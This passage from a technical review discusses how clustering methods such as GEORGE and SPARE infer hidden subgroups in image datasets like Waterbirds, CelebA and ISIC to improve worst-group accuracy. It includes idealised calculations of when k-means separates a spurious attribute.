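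The training settings matter at least as much. Liu and colleagues tuned theirs on validation images with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 40.6%, about the same as GEORGE's ERM baseline. GEORGE did better than that without using group labels to choose checkpoints. But it took its training settings for Waterbirds and CelebA from Sagawa and colleagues, who had used them with true groups, and did not retune them for its much less pure clusters.

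CelebA's classes are also imbalanced, since only 15% of the training images show blond people. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, sampled blond and non-blond people equally often, ignoring gender, and reached 82.9%. Their ERM model reached 79.7%, which is within the margin of error of 82.9% and almost 40 points above the ERM model of Sohoni and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tuned both of their models by trying 50 combinations of settings and picking the best on group-labelled validation data. Much of the CelebA gap therefore seems to depend on tuning, whether or not anyone identifies the blond men in the training set.

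Class imbalance also helps explain why an impure set can work. Most of the errors Liu and colleagues collected on CelebA were blond women, so copying them made the whole blond class more common. They tested this effect on Waterbirds, where waterbirds are the rarer class, by removing the waterbirds on water from the set of errors. This made the set purer, but worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.7%.

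Greater precision may still help. The method in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) found minority groups with higher precision than two alternatives on almost all the datasets tested. It also gave higher worst-group accuracy with each of three ways of retraining. But its recall was also high, at over 80% on CelebA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

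The strongest evidence against GEORGE's CelebA clusters is that group DRO did worse with them than with groups drawn at random within each class. It also did worse than with the two classes as its only groups. Sohoni and colleagues ran both comparisons. A possible reason is that GEORGE splits the non-blond class by difficulty too. If the hardest non-blond images, perhaps women with light brown hair, have the highest loss, group DRO gives them more weight and the model becomes less likely to predict "blond", which would lower its accuracy on blond men. With whole classes or random groups, the hard non-blond images are averaged with easy ones, so the extra weight is more likely to go to the blond class. Sohoni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

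### The repair with BiT

Group DRO had almost as high a worst-group accuracy with clusters from a different embedding as with true labels. Sohoni and colleagues ran the CelebA images through the pretrained network BiT and clustered its 2,048-dimensional embeddings directly with k-means. Group DRO with these clusters reached 87.3% worst-group accuracy, two points below group DRO with true labels, and 91.5% average accuracy. At the thresholds in the table, the best cluster for blond men contains about 940 men and only 70 women. It misses almost a third of the men, but this evidently did little harm to accuracy. In the nearly balanced non-blond class, the clusters separated men from women with roughly 95% accuracy.

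So an algorithm could recover gender from the images without gender labels, but GEORGE's usual procedure did not. It is less clear which part of that procedure was at fault, because the repair changed the network, the number of dimensions and the clustering algorithm together. The ERM embedding may still have contained information about gender. A blond man and a woman with darkish blond hair may have the same loss component but lie far apart in the other directions, which GEORGE had discarded. A linear probe on the full ERM embedding would show whether the information was there, and k-means on that embedding would show whether it formed clusters.

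BiT did worse than the standard version of GEORGE on the other three datasets, so the CelebA result doesn't show that general-purpose embeddings are better for finding subgroups. On the digits, BiT's clusters never isolated the 8s. Gender is probably one of the largest visible differences between photographs of faces, whereas training on everyday photographs does little to teach a network to separate an 8 from other digits. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that task-specific information matters on those datasets. They also found that selecting embeddings by GEORGE's silhouette score would have ruled out BiT on CelebA, so the 87.3% relied on knowing which embedding to pick.

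Newer methods have come close to this figure without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists 84.4% on CelebA for ExMap and 86.1% for its own method. ExMap clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, and the paper's own method splits classes by the network's errors, so neither clusters an ERM embedding.

### Accurate clusters without a gain on ISIC

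On the skin lesions, GEORGE found the groups but failed to improve the model. Images with and without a coloured patch were in different clusters more than 99% of the time. Recall for lesions without a patch was as low as 0.59 only because GEORGE usually divided them among several clusters. Merging these clusters gives a precision above 0.99 and a recall above 0.97.

In 70% of the runs, at least 77% of the images in one patch-free cluster showed biopsied lesions, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues had not defined this group in advance, but identified it afterwards from records of how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis.

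Retraining on the clusters nevertheless left the AUROC for biopsied lesions unchanged and slightly lowered it for lesions without a patch. Better clusters would not have helped, since group DRO with true patch labels did no better than ERM either. It didn't even significantly reduce the training loss on patch-free lesions, although that was its objective. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are *inherently harder*, meaning that no model of the kind they trained could do much better on them with the information in the images. This is especially plausible for the biopsied lesions, because a biopsy lets a pathologist see details under a microscope that a photograph of the skin doesn't contain.

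Later results are similar. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tested six newer methods, including its own, on ISIC. Their AUROC on biopsied lesions ranged from 0.827 to 0.880, compared with 0.875 for ERM.

The choice of metric may also hide an improvement on lesions without a patch. Only benign images have patches, so the AUROC for this group compares two sets of images that both lack them. A network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer raises its scores for both sets. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would barely change if the network stopped doing this, even though fewer benign lesions might then cross a fixed threshold for "malignant". *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) measures accuracy in each group instead and reports gains from training with masks that mark the patch's position. These gains suggest that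 part of the difficulty with patch-free lesions is fixable, but they don't prove that group DRO would have shown a gain on the same metric, because a mask gives the network more information than a group label does.

Finding a group can be useful even if retraining doesn't help. The ERM model's overall AUROC of 0.957 means that it ranks about one in 23 pairs of benign and malignant lesions in the wrong order. When the benign lesion was biopsied, the figure is one in eight, which a hospital would want to know before relying on the model.

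Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, use clustering only for this kind of monitoring. They cluster embeddings from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, together with the predictions of the model under test. On chest X-rays, they consistently found clusters where the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most clusters. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group that weak.

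One cluster of skin-lesion images contained 721 benign and 17 malignant images, and the model's accuracy on it was only 5%. This is less alarming than it looks, because malignant lesions are rare in the dataset and the clustering gave a lot of weight to the model's predictions, so a cluster of images that the model classifies as malignant will consist mostly of false positives. As with GEORGE's loss component, such a cluster may reflect the model's output more than any shared property of the images. The skin-lesion clusters did match visible properties such as the lesion's colour and area, but they mixed male and female patients. Gender has very little effect on how a lesion looks, but it changes much of a picture of a face, and it dominated BiT's clusters of faces.

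## When does clustering split on the spurious attribute rather than on something else?

A clustering algorithm has no information about which attribute matters. It looks for the division that scores best on its own criterion, such as the total squared distance to the cluster centres. The clusters match the spurious attribute only if that division happens to be the same one. An attribute that a network encodes can fail this test in four ways:

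- Its values overlap, so examples with different values have similar embeddings.
- Its values are separate, but other variation within the class is larger.
- Its values are separate, but only a curved or broken boundary divides them.
- It varies together with another attribute, and the clusters follow that one.

The table gives an example of each, for an attribute with two equally common values. It compares the best straight boundary, which a linear probe is trained to find, with two k-means clusters. A score of 50% is chance. The examples and thresholds in this section are original calculations on idealised data, except where the text names a source.

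| Case | Example | Best linear probe | Two k-means clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Gaussians with centres two standard deviations apart | 84% | 84% |
| Larger variation elsewhere | values 1 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.1; unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| Broken boundary | each value occupies two opposite corners of a square | 75% | 50% |
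| Varying together | values 1 apart; a second attribute, with values 4 apart, agrees with the first in 80% of examples | over 99.9% | 80% |

### Overlapping values

Suppose the embeddings vary in only one direction, and the two values of the attribute are equally common and give Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −m and +m. The curvature of the combined density at the midpoint has the same sign as m² − 1, so the midpoint is a single peak when m is below 1 and a dip between two peaks when m is above 1. The density therefore has two peaks only if the centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

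When the two centres are exactly two standard deviations apart, the best rule is to cut at the midpoint. This rule gets 16% of the examples wrong, because the cut is one standard deviation from each centre and 16% of each Gaussian lies past it. More clusters or a better algorithm can't reduce this error, since the embedding contains nothing that distinguishes the overlapping examples.

When one value is rare, the centres must be farther apart to produce a second peak, because the tail of the common value hides the smaller group. If 5% of the class has the rare value, the second peak appears only when the centres are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. At three standard deviations the density still has a single peak, but someone who knew both Gaussians could find 70% of the minority with a precision of 85%. An algorithm that looks for gaps would miss this group, while a Gaussian mixture model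 could in principle recover it with enough data.

Some attributes have no gap because they are continuous. Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every photograph in a version of CelebA, with an opacity anywhere between 0 and 1, and counted it as opaque above 0.5. They clustered heatmaps of what the network relied on rather than embeddings. In one class, where ten of 500 images had an opaque watermark, the cluster for those images contained 30 images, only six of which had one. They offer several possible explanations, including the continuous range of opacities and the small number of minority images.

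### Larger variation elsewhere

Take an attribute that places a share p of a class at one end of an axis and the rest at the other end, a distance D away. Something unrelated, such as pose, varies along a perpendicular axis and follows a Gaussian with standard deviation t. The mean squared distance of the examples from the centre of the class is then

p(1 − p)D² + t².

Splitting by the attribute puts a cluster centre at each end of the first axis and removes the term p(1 − p)D². Cutting the Gaussian through the middle instead gives two halves whose means lie √(2/π)t ≈ 0.80t on either side of the cut, which removes (2/π)t² ≈ 0.64t². Two-way k-means therefore does better by splitting on the attribute when

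p(1 − p)D² > 0.64t².

Slanted cuts don't change this threshold, because near it they remove less than either of the straight ones. The distance it demands grows quickly as the minority shrinks:

| Minority share p | Attribute gives the best split when D exceeds | K-means can still get stuck on the wrong split until D reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6t | 2.0t |
| 20% | 2.0t | 2.5t |
| 5% | 3.7t | 4.6t |
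| 2% | 5.7t | 7.1t |
| 1% | 8.0t | 10.1t |

The last column arises because k-means moves its centres step by step, so it can stay at a split along the pose axis until p(1 − p)D² exceeds t². Between the two thresholds, the attribute gives the better split, but whether k-means finds it depends on where the centres start.

Whatever the value of p, the attribute has to account for at least 39% of the variance in these two directions. This is harder when one value is rare, because few examples contribute to the variance. The same distance between men and women could split CelebA's non-blond class by gender but not its blond class. Men make up 48% of the non-blond class, where the threshold distance is 1.6t, and under 6% of the blond class, where it is 3.4t.

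These thresholds are lenient because they assume that the examples do not spread out along the attribute's own axis. If both groups are round clouds with standard deviation t, k-means can also cut off the near side of the majority along with the minority. With a 5% minority at a distance of 4t, the best two clusters do this. One of them contains almost the whole minority and 27% of the majority, so its precision is only 16%. At 5t, the cut moves into the gap between the groups and precision rises to 82%. GEORGE's best cluster for blond men also had high recall and low precision, but GEORGE uses Gaussian mixtures, so the cause may differ.

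A Gaussian mixture model is less likely than k-means to split on large variation unrelated to the spurious attribute. If that variation is Gaussian, a single component already fits it, so splitting it in two barely improves the fit. But this advantage disappears if the unrelated variation forms separate clusters, such as gulls and ducks.

### Why a successful linear probe is not enough

In the table's second example, a linear probe identifies the attribute almost perfectly, while k-means on the same embeddings does no better than chance. The probe learns from its training labels which direction separates the attribute, and it can ignore all the others, however much the examples vary along them. K-means has no labels, so every direction counts in proportion to its variance.

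The two are still related. An example x belongs to the cluster with centre c₁ instead of c₂ when

|x − c₁|² < |x − c₂|².

When we compare a point x's squared distances to two cluster centers, the |x|² terms cancel, so the boundary between any two k-means clusters is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in many dimensions. Two k-means clusters therefore can't match an attribute better than the best linear classifier does. A good linear probe result shows only that a suitable boundary exists, not that k-means will find it.

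A probe also has to be tested on examples it was not trained on. Waterbirds has 1,113 training images of waterbirds, and a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 entries. With more entries than images, a linear classifier can normally fit any labelling of those images, including a random one.

### Broken boundaries and companion attributes

The third example in the table, the square whose opposite corners share a value, is an *exclusive-or* pattern. With two clusters, k-means groups neighbouring corners together, so each cluster mixes the values equally. With three clusters, two corners get their own and the other two share one, for an average purity of 75%. With four, every cluster is pure.

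Exclusive-or is the opposite of the previous case. A linear probe reaches at most 75% accuracy, while clustering works perfectly with enough clusters. Clustering with a larger k may therefore still work when a probe does poorly.

A majority group with several parts causes a similar problem. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) builds a two-dimensional test set in which one class has a majority group of four tight clumps, at (1, 5), (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 1), and a minority group of one clump at (0, 4). All five clumps have the same number of examples. A straight line separates the groups, but the best two k-means clusters put the minority together with the clump at (1, 5), because the majority is so stretched out that keeping it in one cluster would increase the total squared distance to the cluster centers. The minority still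 shares a cluster when k-means uses three clusters, and it takes four to isolate the minority.

Zeng and colleagues ran k-means on this set with two clusters per class and got an *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) of 0.55. The ARI measures how well the clusters agree with the true groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

When attributes are correlated, a cluster may contain much of the minority group even though the clustering split on a different attribute. Suppose 5% of waterbirds are on land, half of all waterbirds are ducks, and ducks differ from gulls far more than land differs from water in the embedding. If 80% of the waterbirds on land are ducks, the duck cluster has a recall of 80% for waterbirds on land. But its precision is only 8%, so retraining on it would mostly change how the model treats ducks.

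A companion attribute can also make a group easier to find. Suppose a 5% minority differs from the rest of its class in two attributes, each by 3t along its own axis. Neither difference alone reaches the 3.7t that two-way k-means requires, but together they put the minority √(3² + 3²)t ≈ 4.2t away, which is enough. However, an image with only one of the two attributes is equally far from both centres, so unrelated details such as pose determine which cluster it joins. In real data, many attributes vary together in this way.

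### How many clusters?

More clusters help with rare groups because each further cut through the unrelated variation removes less variance than the one before. In the earlier example of a 5% minority with one unrelated direction, three clusters can either cut the pose axis into three, which removes 0.81t², or isolate the minority and cut the majority in half, which removes 0.0475D² + 0.95 × 0.64t². The second option removes more variance once D exceeds about 2.1t, compared with 3.7t for two clusters. This is a good reason for GEORGE's overclustering step.

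Adding clusters helps less when the examples vary in more directions, because the extra clusters have more variation to split. When the examples vary equally in two unrelated directions, the threshold for three clusters is about 3.1t. Real embeddings vary in many more directions, so finding a rare group may take dozens of clusters.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, went much further than GEORGE. They clustered CLIP embeddings within each class using affinity propagation, an algorithm that picks representative examples and sets the number of clusters itself. They measured *purity*, the share of examples whose attribute value is the most common one in their cluster. The last column of the table, calculated from their group counts, gives the purity when each class is left as a single cluster. MetaShift, which the earlier experiments did not use, consists of photographs of cats and dogs with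 different objects or furniture in the background.

| Dataset | Clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The CelebA result is the impressive one. Purity looks almost as high on Waterbirds, but mostly because nearly all the birds are on their usual background. The MetaShift clusters average ten images each, and clusters that small would be somewhat purer than the whole class even if the images were assigned at random. Luo and colleagues note that some of the small clusters may reflect pose or lighting.

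Group DRO can use many small clusters because it minimizes only the worst cluster's loss. If each cluster contains examples from only one group, a group's average loss is a weighted average of its clusters' losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst cluster. Reducing that loss therefore also limits the worst group's loss, however many clusters each group is split into. Majority clusters that the model already handles well get little weight.

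This tolerance has limits, as Sohoni and colleagues found when they fixed the number of clusters per class on U-MNIST instead of letting GEORGE choose it:

| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

ERM reached 93.9%. Each class contains five digits, so five clusters can match the digits, but two clusters have to mix them. The difference between five and ten clusters is probably noise, since the margins of error on this dataset were about 0.6 points. Sohoni and colleagues saw similar trends on their other datasets and attribute the decline to clusters that are fragmented and less meaningful.

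Chance is probably part of the reason too. With 100 clusters per class, each cluster gets only about 60 of the 12,000 validation images. If a model were 96% accurate on every cluster, random variation alone would put the measured accuracy of the worst one at about 89%. GEORGE chooses its checkpoint by worst-cluster accuracy, so with this many clusters the choice depends heavily on luck. Tiny clusters can also cause problems in training, because one with a few mislabelled or unreadable images can have the highest loss and receive most of the weight.

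Fragmented clusters hurt DFR more than group DRO, because DFR takes the same number of examples from every group. Suppose the algorithm splits the majority into 19 clusters and leaves a 5% minority in one. Sampling equally from all 20 clusters reproduces the original 95:5 ratio, even though every cluster is pure. Luo and colleagues therefore merge clusters that look nearly redundant before balancing them. When they retrained the last layer on real training images balanced this way, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.8% on Waterbirds, from 44.6% to 69.0% on CelebA and from 64.2% to 67.9% on MetaShift. Their full method, which also generates synthetic images for the rare clusters, raised worst-group accuracy further.

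### Algorithms that follow neighbours or density

UMAP, spectral clustering and density-based clustering rely on which examples are close neighbours, so they can follow cluster shapes that k-means splits. In the table's second example, the two values form long, parallel strips. If the strips contain enough examples, nearly all of each point's neighbours lie in its own strip. A method based on neighbours can then separate the strips, even though they are much longer than the gap between them.

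This advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a class has 1,113 images, 5% of them form a minority that lies 3t from the majority, and 100 unrelated directions each have a standard deviation of t. The squared distance between two random images with the same attribute value averages 200t², with a standard deviation of 28t². A difference in the attribute adds only 9t² to that average. A minority image's ten nearest neighbours would include about one other minority image on average, so a map that keeps neighbours together would leave the minority scattered.

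UMAP also tends to create groups. Delzer and Bender found that it generally separated groups more sharply than t-SNE, an older method for drawing such maps, but often broke the majority into several pieces, which can mislead anyone who doesn't know how many groups to expect. Sohoni and colleagues found that UMAP usually improved the clustering of their ERM embeddings, but that the pretrained BiT embeddings clustered somewhat better without it.

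*Spectral clustering* builds a graph that links each example to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer ones. It then computes a few new coordinates for each example from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes these links. Examples connected by many strong links end up close together in the new coordinates, where an algorithm such as k-means clusters them. For example, two rings of points, one inside the other, become two compact clusters. The result can depend on the number of neighbours and the strength of the links, both of which the user has to choose.

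*Density-based clustering* groups points that lie in crowded regions. Its best-known algorithm, DBSCAN, has two settings, a radius ε and a count m. A point with at least m others within ε is a core point. DBSCAN joins core points that lie within ε of one another into a cluster, adds any other points within ε of a core point, and labels the rest as outliers. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance, and the clusters can have any shape.

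The drawback is that one pair of settings has to suit both common and rare groups. Waterbirds has about 19 times as many waterbirds on water as on land. If these two groups were equally wide Gaussian clouds, the rare group would be only as dense at its centre as the common group is 2.4 standard deviations from its own centre. If the settings are too strict for the rare group, its members become outliers, and if they are too loose, the two groups can merge through the points between them.

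Clustering can work badly, as Zeng and colleagues found when they embedded the Waterbirds images with a pretrained ResNet-50 and clustered them within each class. K-means reached an ARI of 0.39, while DBSCAN scored 0.00 with ordinary distances and 0.04 with distances based on angles. The ARI is exactly zero when every point gets the same label, for example because all of them are outliers. The ε values they tried, from 0.1 to 0.7, may have been too small for ordinary distances in this embedding, so the zero is weak evidence about how DBSCAN would perform with better settings.

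They then trained a model using group DRO and the DBSCAN groups from the angle-based distances. Its worst-group accuracy was 14.2%, far below the 60.7% of ERM. A likely explanation is that the outliers, which they had discarded before training, included many birds on unusual backgrounds. Without those images, the background would predict the class even better in the training set than before.

Delzer and Bender had little success with automatic clustering either. In their hardest datasets, the minority made up ten of the 500 images in a class. They computed spectral coordinates from the network's heatmaps and tried k-means, DBSCAN, HDBSCAN (a version of DBSCAN that allows varying density) and agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest clusters. Only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. Drawing the clusters by hand on UMAP and t-SNE maps worked much better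 on simple images, but it required extensive tuning and enough knowledge of the data to recognise the right clusters. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious attribute could get the same result.

In CelebA, the maps often grouped photographs by background colour, so gender couldn't be recovered even by hand. In tissue images from two hospitals, a black bar covering part of a few images stood out more than the intended target, a difference in staining. Choosing another algorithm doesn't help when something else in the data is more prominent than the spurious attribute.

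### The network decides what is separable

The network that produces the embedding affects how the data cluster at least as much as the clustering algorithm does. On U-MNIST, the individual digits formed distinct clusters in the embeddings from Sohoni and colleagues' convolutional network but not in those from their fully connected one.

A plausible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can easily represent a stroke or loop wherever it occurs. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel and has to learn the same shape again for each position. It can still learn to tell low digits from high ones, but it may not represent each digit consistently. The comparison uses two plots and doesn't measure cluster quality, so it shows that architecture can matter but not how much.

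Luo and colleagues provide numbers for larger networks, although these differ in their training data and methods as well as in architecture. They compared the purity of clusters from CLIP, ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a network that learns from images without any labels:

| Dataset | One cluster per class | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 86.9% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 58.0% | 95.6% | 87.4% | 98.2% |
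| MetaShift | 63.2% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 72.5% |

They describe all three as achieving high purity, but DINOv2's purity on Waterbirds is less than one point above that of the unsplit classes. Its clusters there carry almost no information about the background, perhaps because they follow the bird's species or pose instead. On CelebA, DINOv2 separates men from women much better than ResNet-50 does.

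## Does clustering early in training separate the groups better?

How well a network separates the groups depends on its architecture and how long it has trained. GEORGE clusters the embeddings of a fully trained network. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPARE, which clusters after only one or two passes through the training data. A network often learns the spurious attribute before the core feature, so its early predictions can reveal which images have the misleading value. SPARE beats GEORGE by a wide margin on standard benchmarks, but the two methods differ in several ways besides timing.

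### How SPARE works

SPARE first trains an ordinary ERM network for one or two *epochs*, or passes through the training data. It then clusters the examples of each class by the network's output, for example with k-means, and picks the number of clusters by silhouette score. In the second stage, it favours small clusters by sampling each example with probability proportional to (1/m)^λ, where m is the size of the example's cluster. With λ = 1, every cluster in a class supplies the same number of examples on average.

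SPARE sets λ to 1 if the silhouette score is at least 0.9, and to 2 or 3 otherwise. On Waterbirds it used 3. If the clusters had matched the true groups exactly, a λ of 3 would have drawn about (1,057/56)² ≈ 356 waterbirds on land for every one on water, so the small cluster was presumably much larger than the true minority group.

SPARE clusters the class scores from the last linear layer, not the full embedding. In a two-class task, the difference between the two scores is the same as GEORGE's loss component, apart from scale and a constant. On Waterbirds, the two methods therefore cluster almost the same quantity, but GEORGE does so at the end of training and SPARE after about 75 steps.

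With more classes, the output holds more information. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST with five classes of two digits each. In each class, 99.5% of the images share a colour specific to that class, and only about 50 of the 10,000 training images have one of the four wrong colours. A 0 in the usual colour of the 4s and 5s gets a high score for that class, so the output shows which wrong colour the digit has.

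CelebA was an exception. There, SPARE worked better on embeddings from the layer before the output, so its CelebA results come from those.

The procedure takes only slightly longer than ERM. On Waterbirds, k-means took 0.07 seconds, and the whole procedure took an hour and 16 minutes, compared with an hour and 12 minutes for ERM.

### What the theory predicts

The theory behind SPARE models each input as x = v_c + v_s + ξ, where v_c is the core feature of its class, v_s is a spurious feature and ξ is random noise. All the features are orthogonal to one another. The network has two layers and starts from random weights. Early in training, it behaves almost like a linear function of its input.

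Theorem 4.1 gives the contribution of each feature to the output after t training steps, up to small errors:

core feature: a · t · |v_c|² · n_c / n

spurious feature: a · t · |v_s|² · (n_same − n_other) / n

Here n is the number of training examples and n_c is the number in class c. The spurious feature occurs in n_same examples of class c and n_other examples of the other class. The constant a is the same in both lines. The spurious feature's contribution grows with its squared magnitude times the difference in how often it occurs in the two classes.

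Suppose the classes are equally large and 95% of each has its usual background. The core feature's factor is 0.5, and the background's is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. The background dominates when its squared magnitude is more than 0.5/0.45 ≈ 1.1 times the core feature's. If only 60% of each class has its usual background, the background's factor is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and its squared magnitude has to be more than 0.5/0.1 = 5 times the core feature's.

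Clustering can work even if the background doesn't dominate. Every example in a class has the same core feature, so the core feature shifts the outputs of both groups equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Corollary 4.2 makes this precise. Let every majority group have at least K examples and every minority group at most k. Relative to a constant shared by the class, the output is then at least

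a · t · (|v_s|² (K − k)/n + noise)

for nearly all majority examples, and at most

a · t · (−|v_s|² (K − k)/n + noise)

for nearly all minority examples. The two groups separate if this gap is large compared with the noise.

The table shows the formula's results for four training sets. The calculations are original and assume that every feature has a length of 1 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. A positive contribution favours the first class, which is "waterbird" or "blond" in the real datasets.

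| Training set | First value of the attribute | Second value | Gap | Gap in standard deviations of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes, 95% correlation | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| Balanced classes, 60% correlation | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Waterbirds (water, land) | 0.18 | −0.72 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| CelebA (women, men) | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

The gap for gender in CelebA is only about a ninth of the gap for the background in Waterbirds. The non-blond class is so much larger that it contains more women than the blond class, so the features of both genders push the output towards "not blond". Non-blond women count as a minority group in this literature, but they outnumber both majority groups, so K − k is negative and the corollary guarantees nothing. This could explain why SPARE needed embeddings on CelebA. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues suggest instead that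 CelebA is more complex and the extra dimensions help.

The proof also covers an attribute value that is rare in every class, such as a desert background in a dataset of land and water scenes. This value contributes almost nothing to the output, so the output for a waterbird in the desert is about midway between the outputs for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

A second result, Theorem 4.3, concerns a slightly later stage, when the nearly linear model has finished learning. It depends on each feature's *noise-to-signal ratio*, R = σ/|v|, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the feature. For a majority example, the core feature contributes at most about

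√2 · R_s / R_c

to the output, where R_s belongs to the spurious feature and R_c to the core feature. The labels are +1 and −1, so the bound is informative only if it is well below 1. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most 0.14 and the network relies almost entirely on the spurious one. Strictly, the theorem also requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, which a constant 5% does not.

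Neither result shows that early clusters are better than late ones. In Theorem 4.1, the gap and the noise grow at the same rate, so the formula doesn't give a best time to cluster. It also describes only the start of training.

### What happens if the attribute is entangled?

The theory's assumptions exclude much of what makes an attribute entangled. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues did not test the next two points, which are inferences from those assumptions.

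The first concerns orthogonality. In the balanced example with 60% correlation, the gap between the groups falls from 0.20 to zero if the direction that separates the backgrounds has a cosine of −0.2 with the direction that separates the classes. A positive cosine would widen the gap. With 95% correlation, the cosine would have to be −0.9 to close the gap, so overlap between the two directions matters most when the correlation is weak.

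The second is that the theory covers only attributes that a linear function can recover from the input. In the nearly linear phase, the network's weights move roughly along the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. If an attribute follows the exclusive-or pattern of opposite corners, both of its values have the same average input, so the network's average output is the same for both and the theory doesn't apply.

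For real images, it is unclear what counts as "the input". The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large image collection rather than randomly initialized. Such a network may start out nearly linear in its pretrained features instead of its pixels, in which case the theorem's argument would apply to many more attributes. The theorem also requires more training examples than input dimensions, but Waterbirds has 4,795 images, and each image has far more pixel values than that.

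SPARE can succeed where its theory doesn't apply. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested it on strings of +1s and −1s. In one dataset, the spurious feature was the product of a few entries and the core feature was the product of more entries. No linear function of the entries can predict either product. SPARE still identified the minority examples well because the network learned the spurious product long before the core one.

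Early clustering did worse on data where both features had a "staircase" structure, in which learning simple parts helps the network learn harder ones. The network learned the core and spurious features of this data at the same time. Qiu and colleagues measured success by the *Jaccard score*, the number of examples that the inferred and true minority groups share, divided by the number in either group. It never exceeded 0.5, the score of two equally large sets that share two-thirds of their members. The result was similar on Domino images, which join a picture with the core feature to one with the spurious feature. Retraining on the inferred groups didn't improve worst-group accuracy.

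So how much earlier the network learns the spurious feature seems to matter more than linearity. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks favour early methods because their spurious features are much simpler than their core features. They also show that a strong correlation helps, because once the network has learned a spurious feature that agrees with the class in a share p of examples, the training signal for the core feature shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of its normal size. The signal falls to 19% when p is 95%, which leaves a long interval in which to cluster, but only to 96% when p is 60%.

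Newer work still relies on a head start or a clean separation of features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) extends the theory of early training to several spurious attributes, but assumes that the network has a separate part for each one and another for the core feature. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* assumes that the first model's prediction matches the spurious attribute except with a small probability ε. The minority's share of that model's errors is then

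(1 − ε)(1 − p) / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

At p = 0.95, this share is 72% if ε is 0.02 but 27% if ε is 0.125. The second case fits the early network of Liu and colleagues, where about 26% of the misclassified waterbirds were minority examples. So if a network departs even modestly from relying only on the background, the group consists mostly of majority examples.

### Results against GEORGE

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

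| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | SPARE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 0.0% | 76.4% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 76.2% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 54.9% | 90.3% | 88.9% |

SPARE outperformed even group DRO with true groups on all three datasets, and it outperformed GEORGE on UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes. Its average accuracy on CelebA was lower than GEORGE's (91.1% versus 94.6%).

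The table overstates the benefit of early clustering. Its 76.2% for GEORGE on Waterbirds matches the score Sohoni and colleagues got with reweighted validation images. They got 83.3% without reweighting, which cuts SPARE's lead from 15 points to 8. The methods also retrain differently. GEORGE uses group DRO, which scored 87.6% when given SPARE's groups. That is about four points above GEORGE's 83.3%, and some of that gap may come from other training settings rather than the groups.

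SPARE also used group labels on these benchmarks. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues chose the clustering epoch on validation images with known groups, by maximising recall for the group that the clusters recovered worst. They searched only the first one or two epochs, so they used the labels to choose between few options. But they couldn't have chosen the epoch from the theory instead, because its limits on t contain unknown constants.

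The CelebA result is the most striking because GEORGE failed on this dataset. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues measured what the clusters had captured using *Cramér's V*, which rates the association between two sets of categories from 0 to 1. SPARE's groups were most strongly associated with gender. The groups from Just Train Twice and from EIIL, which splits the data so that a trained model behaves as differently as possible on each part, were associated mainly with blond hair, which is the class itself.

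This supports the claim that SPARE found the spurious attribute, but the contrast is partly due to how the methods form groups. Just Train Twice collects errors from all classes, and on CelebA most of those errors come from the rare blond class, whereas SPARE divides each class separately. The comparison also leaves out GEORGE, which divides each class separately as well.

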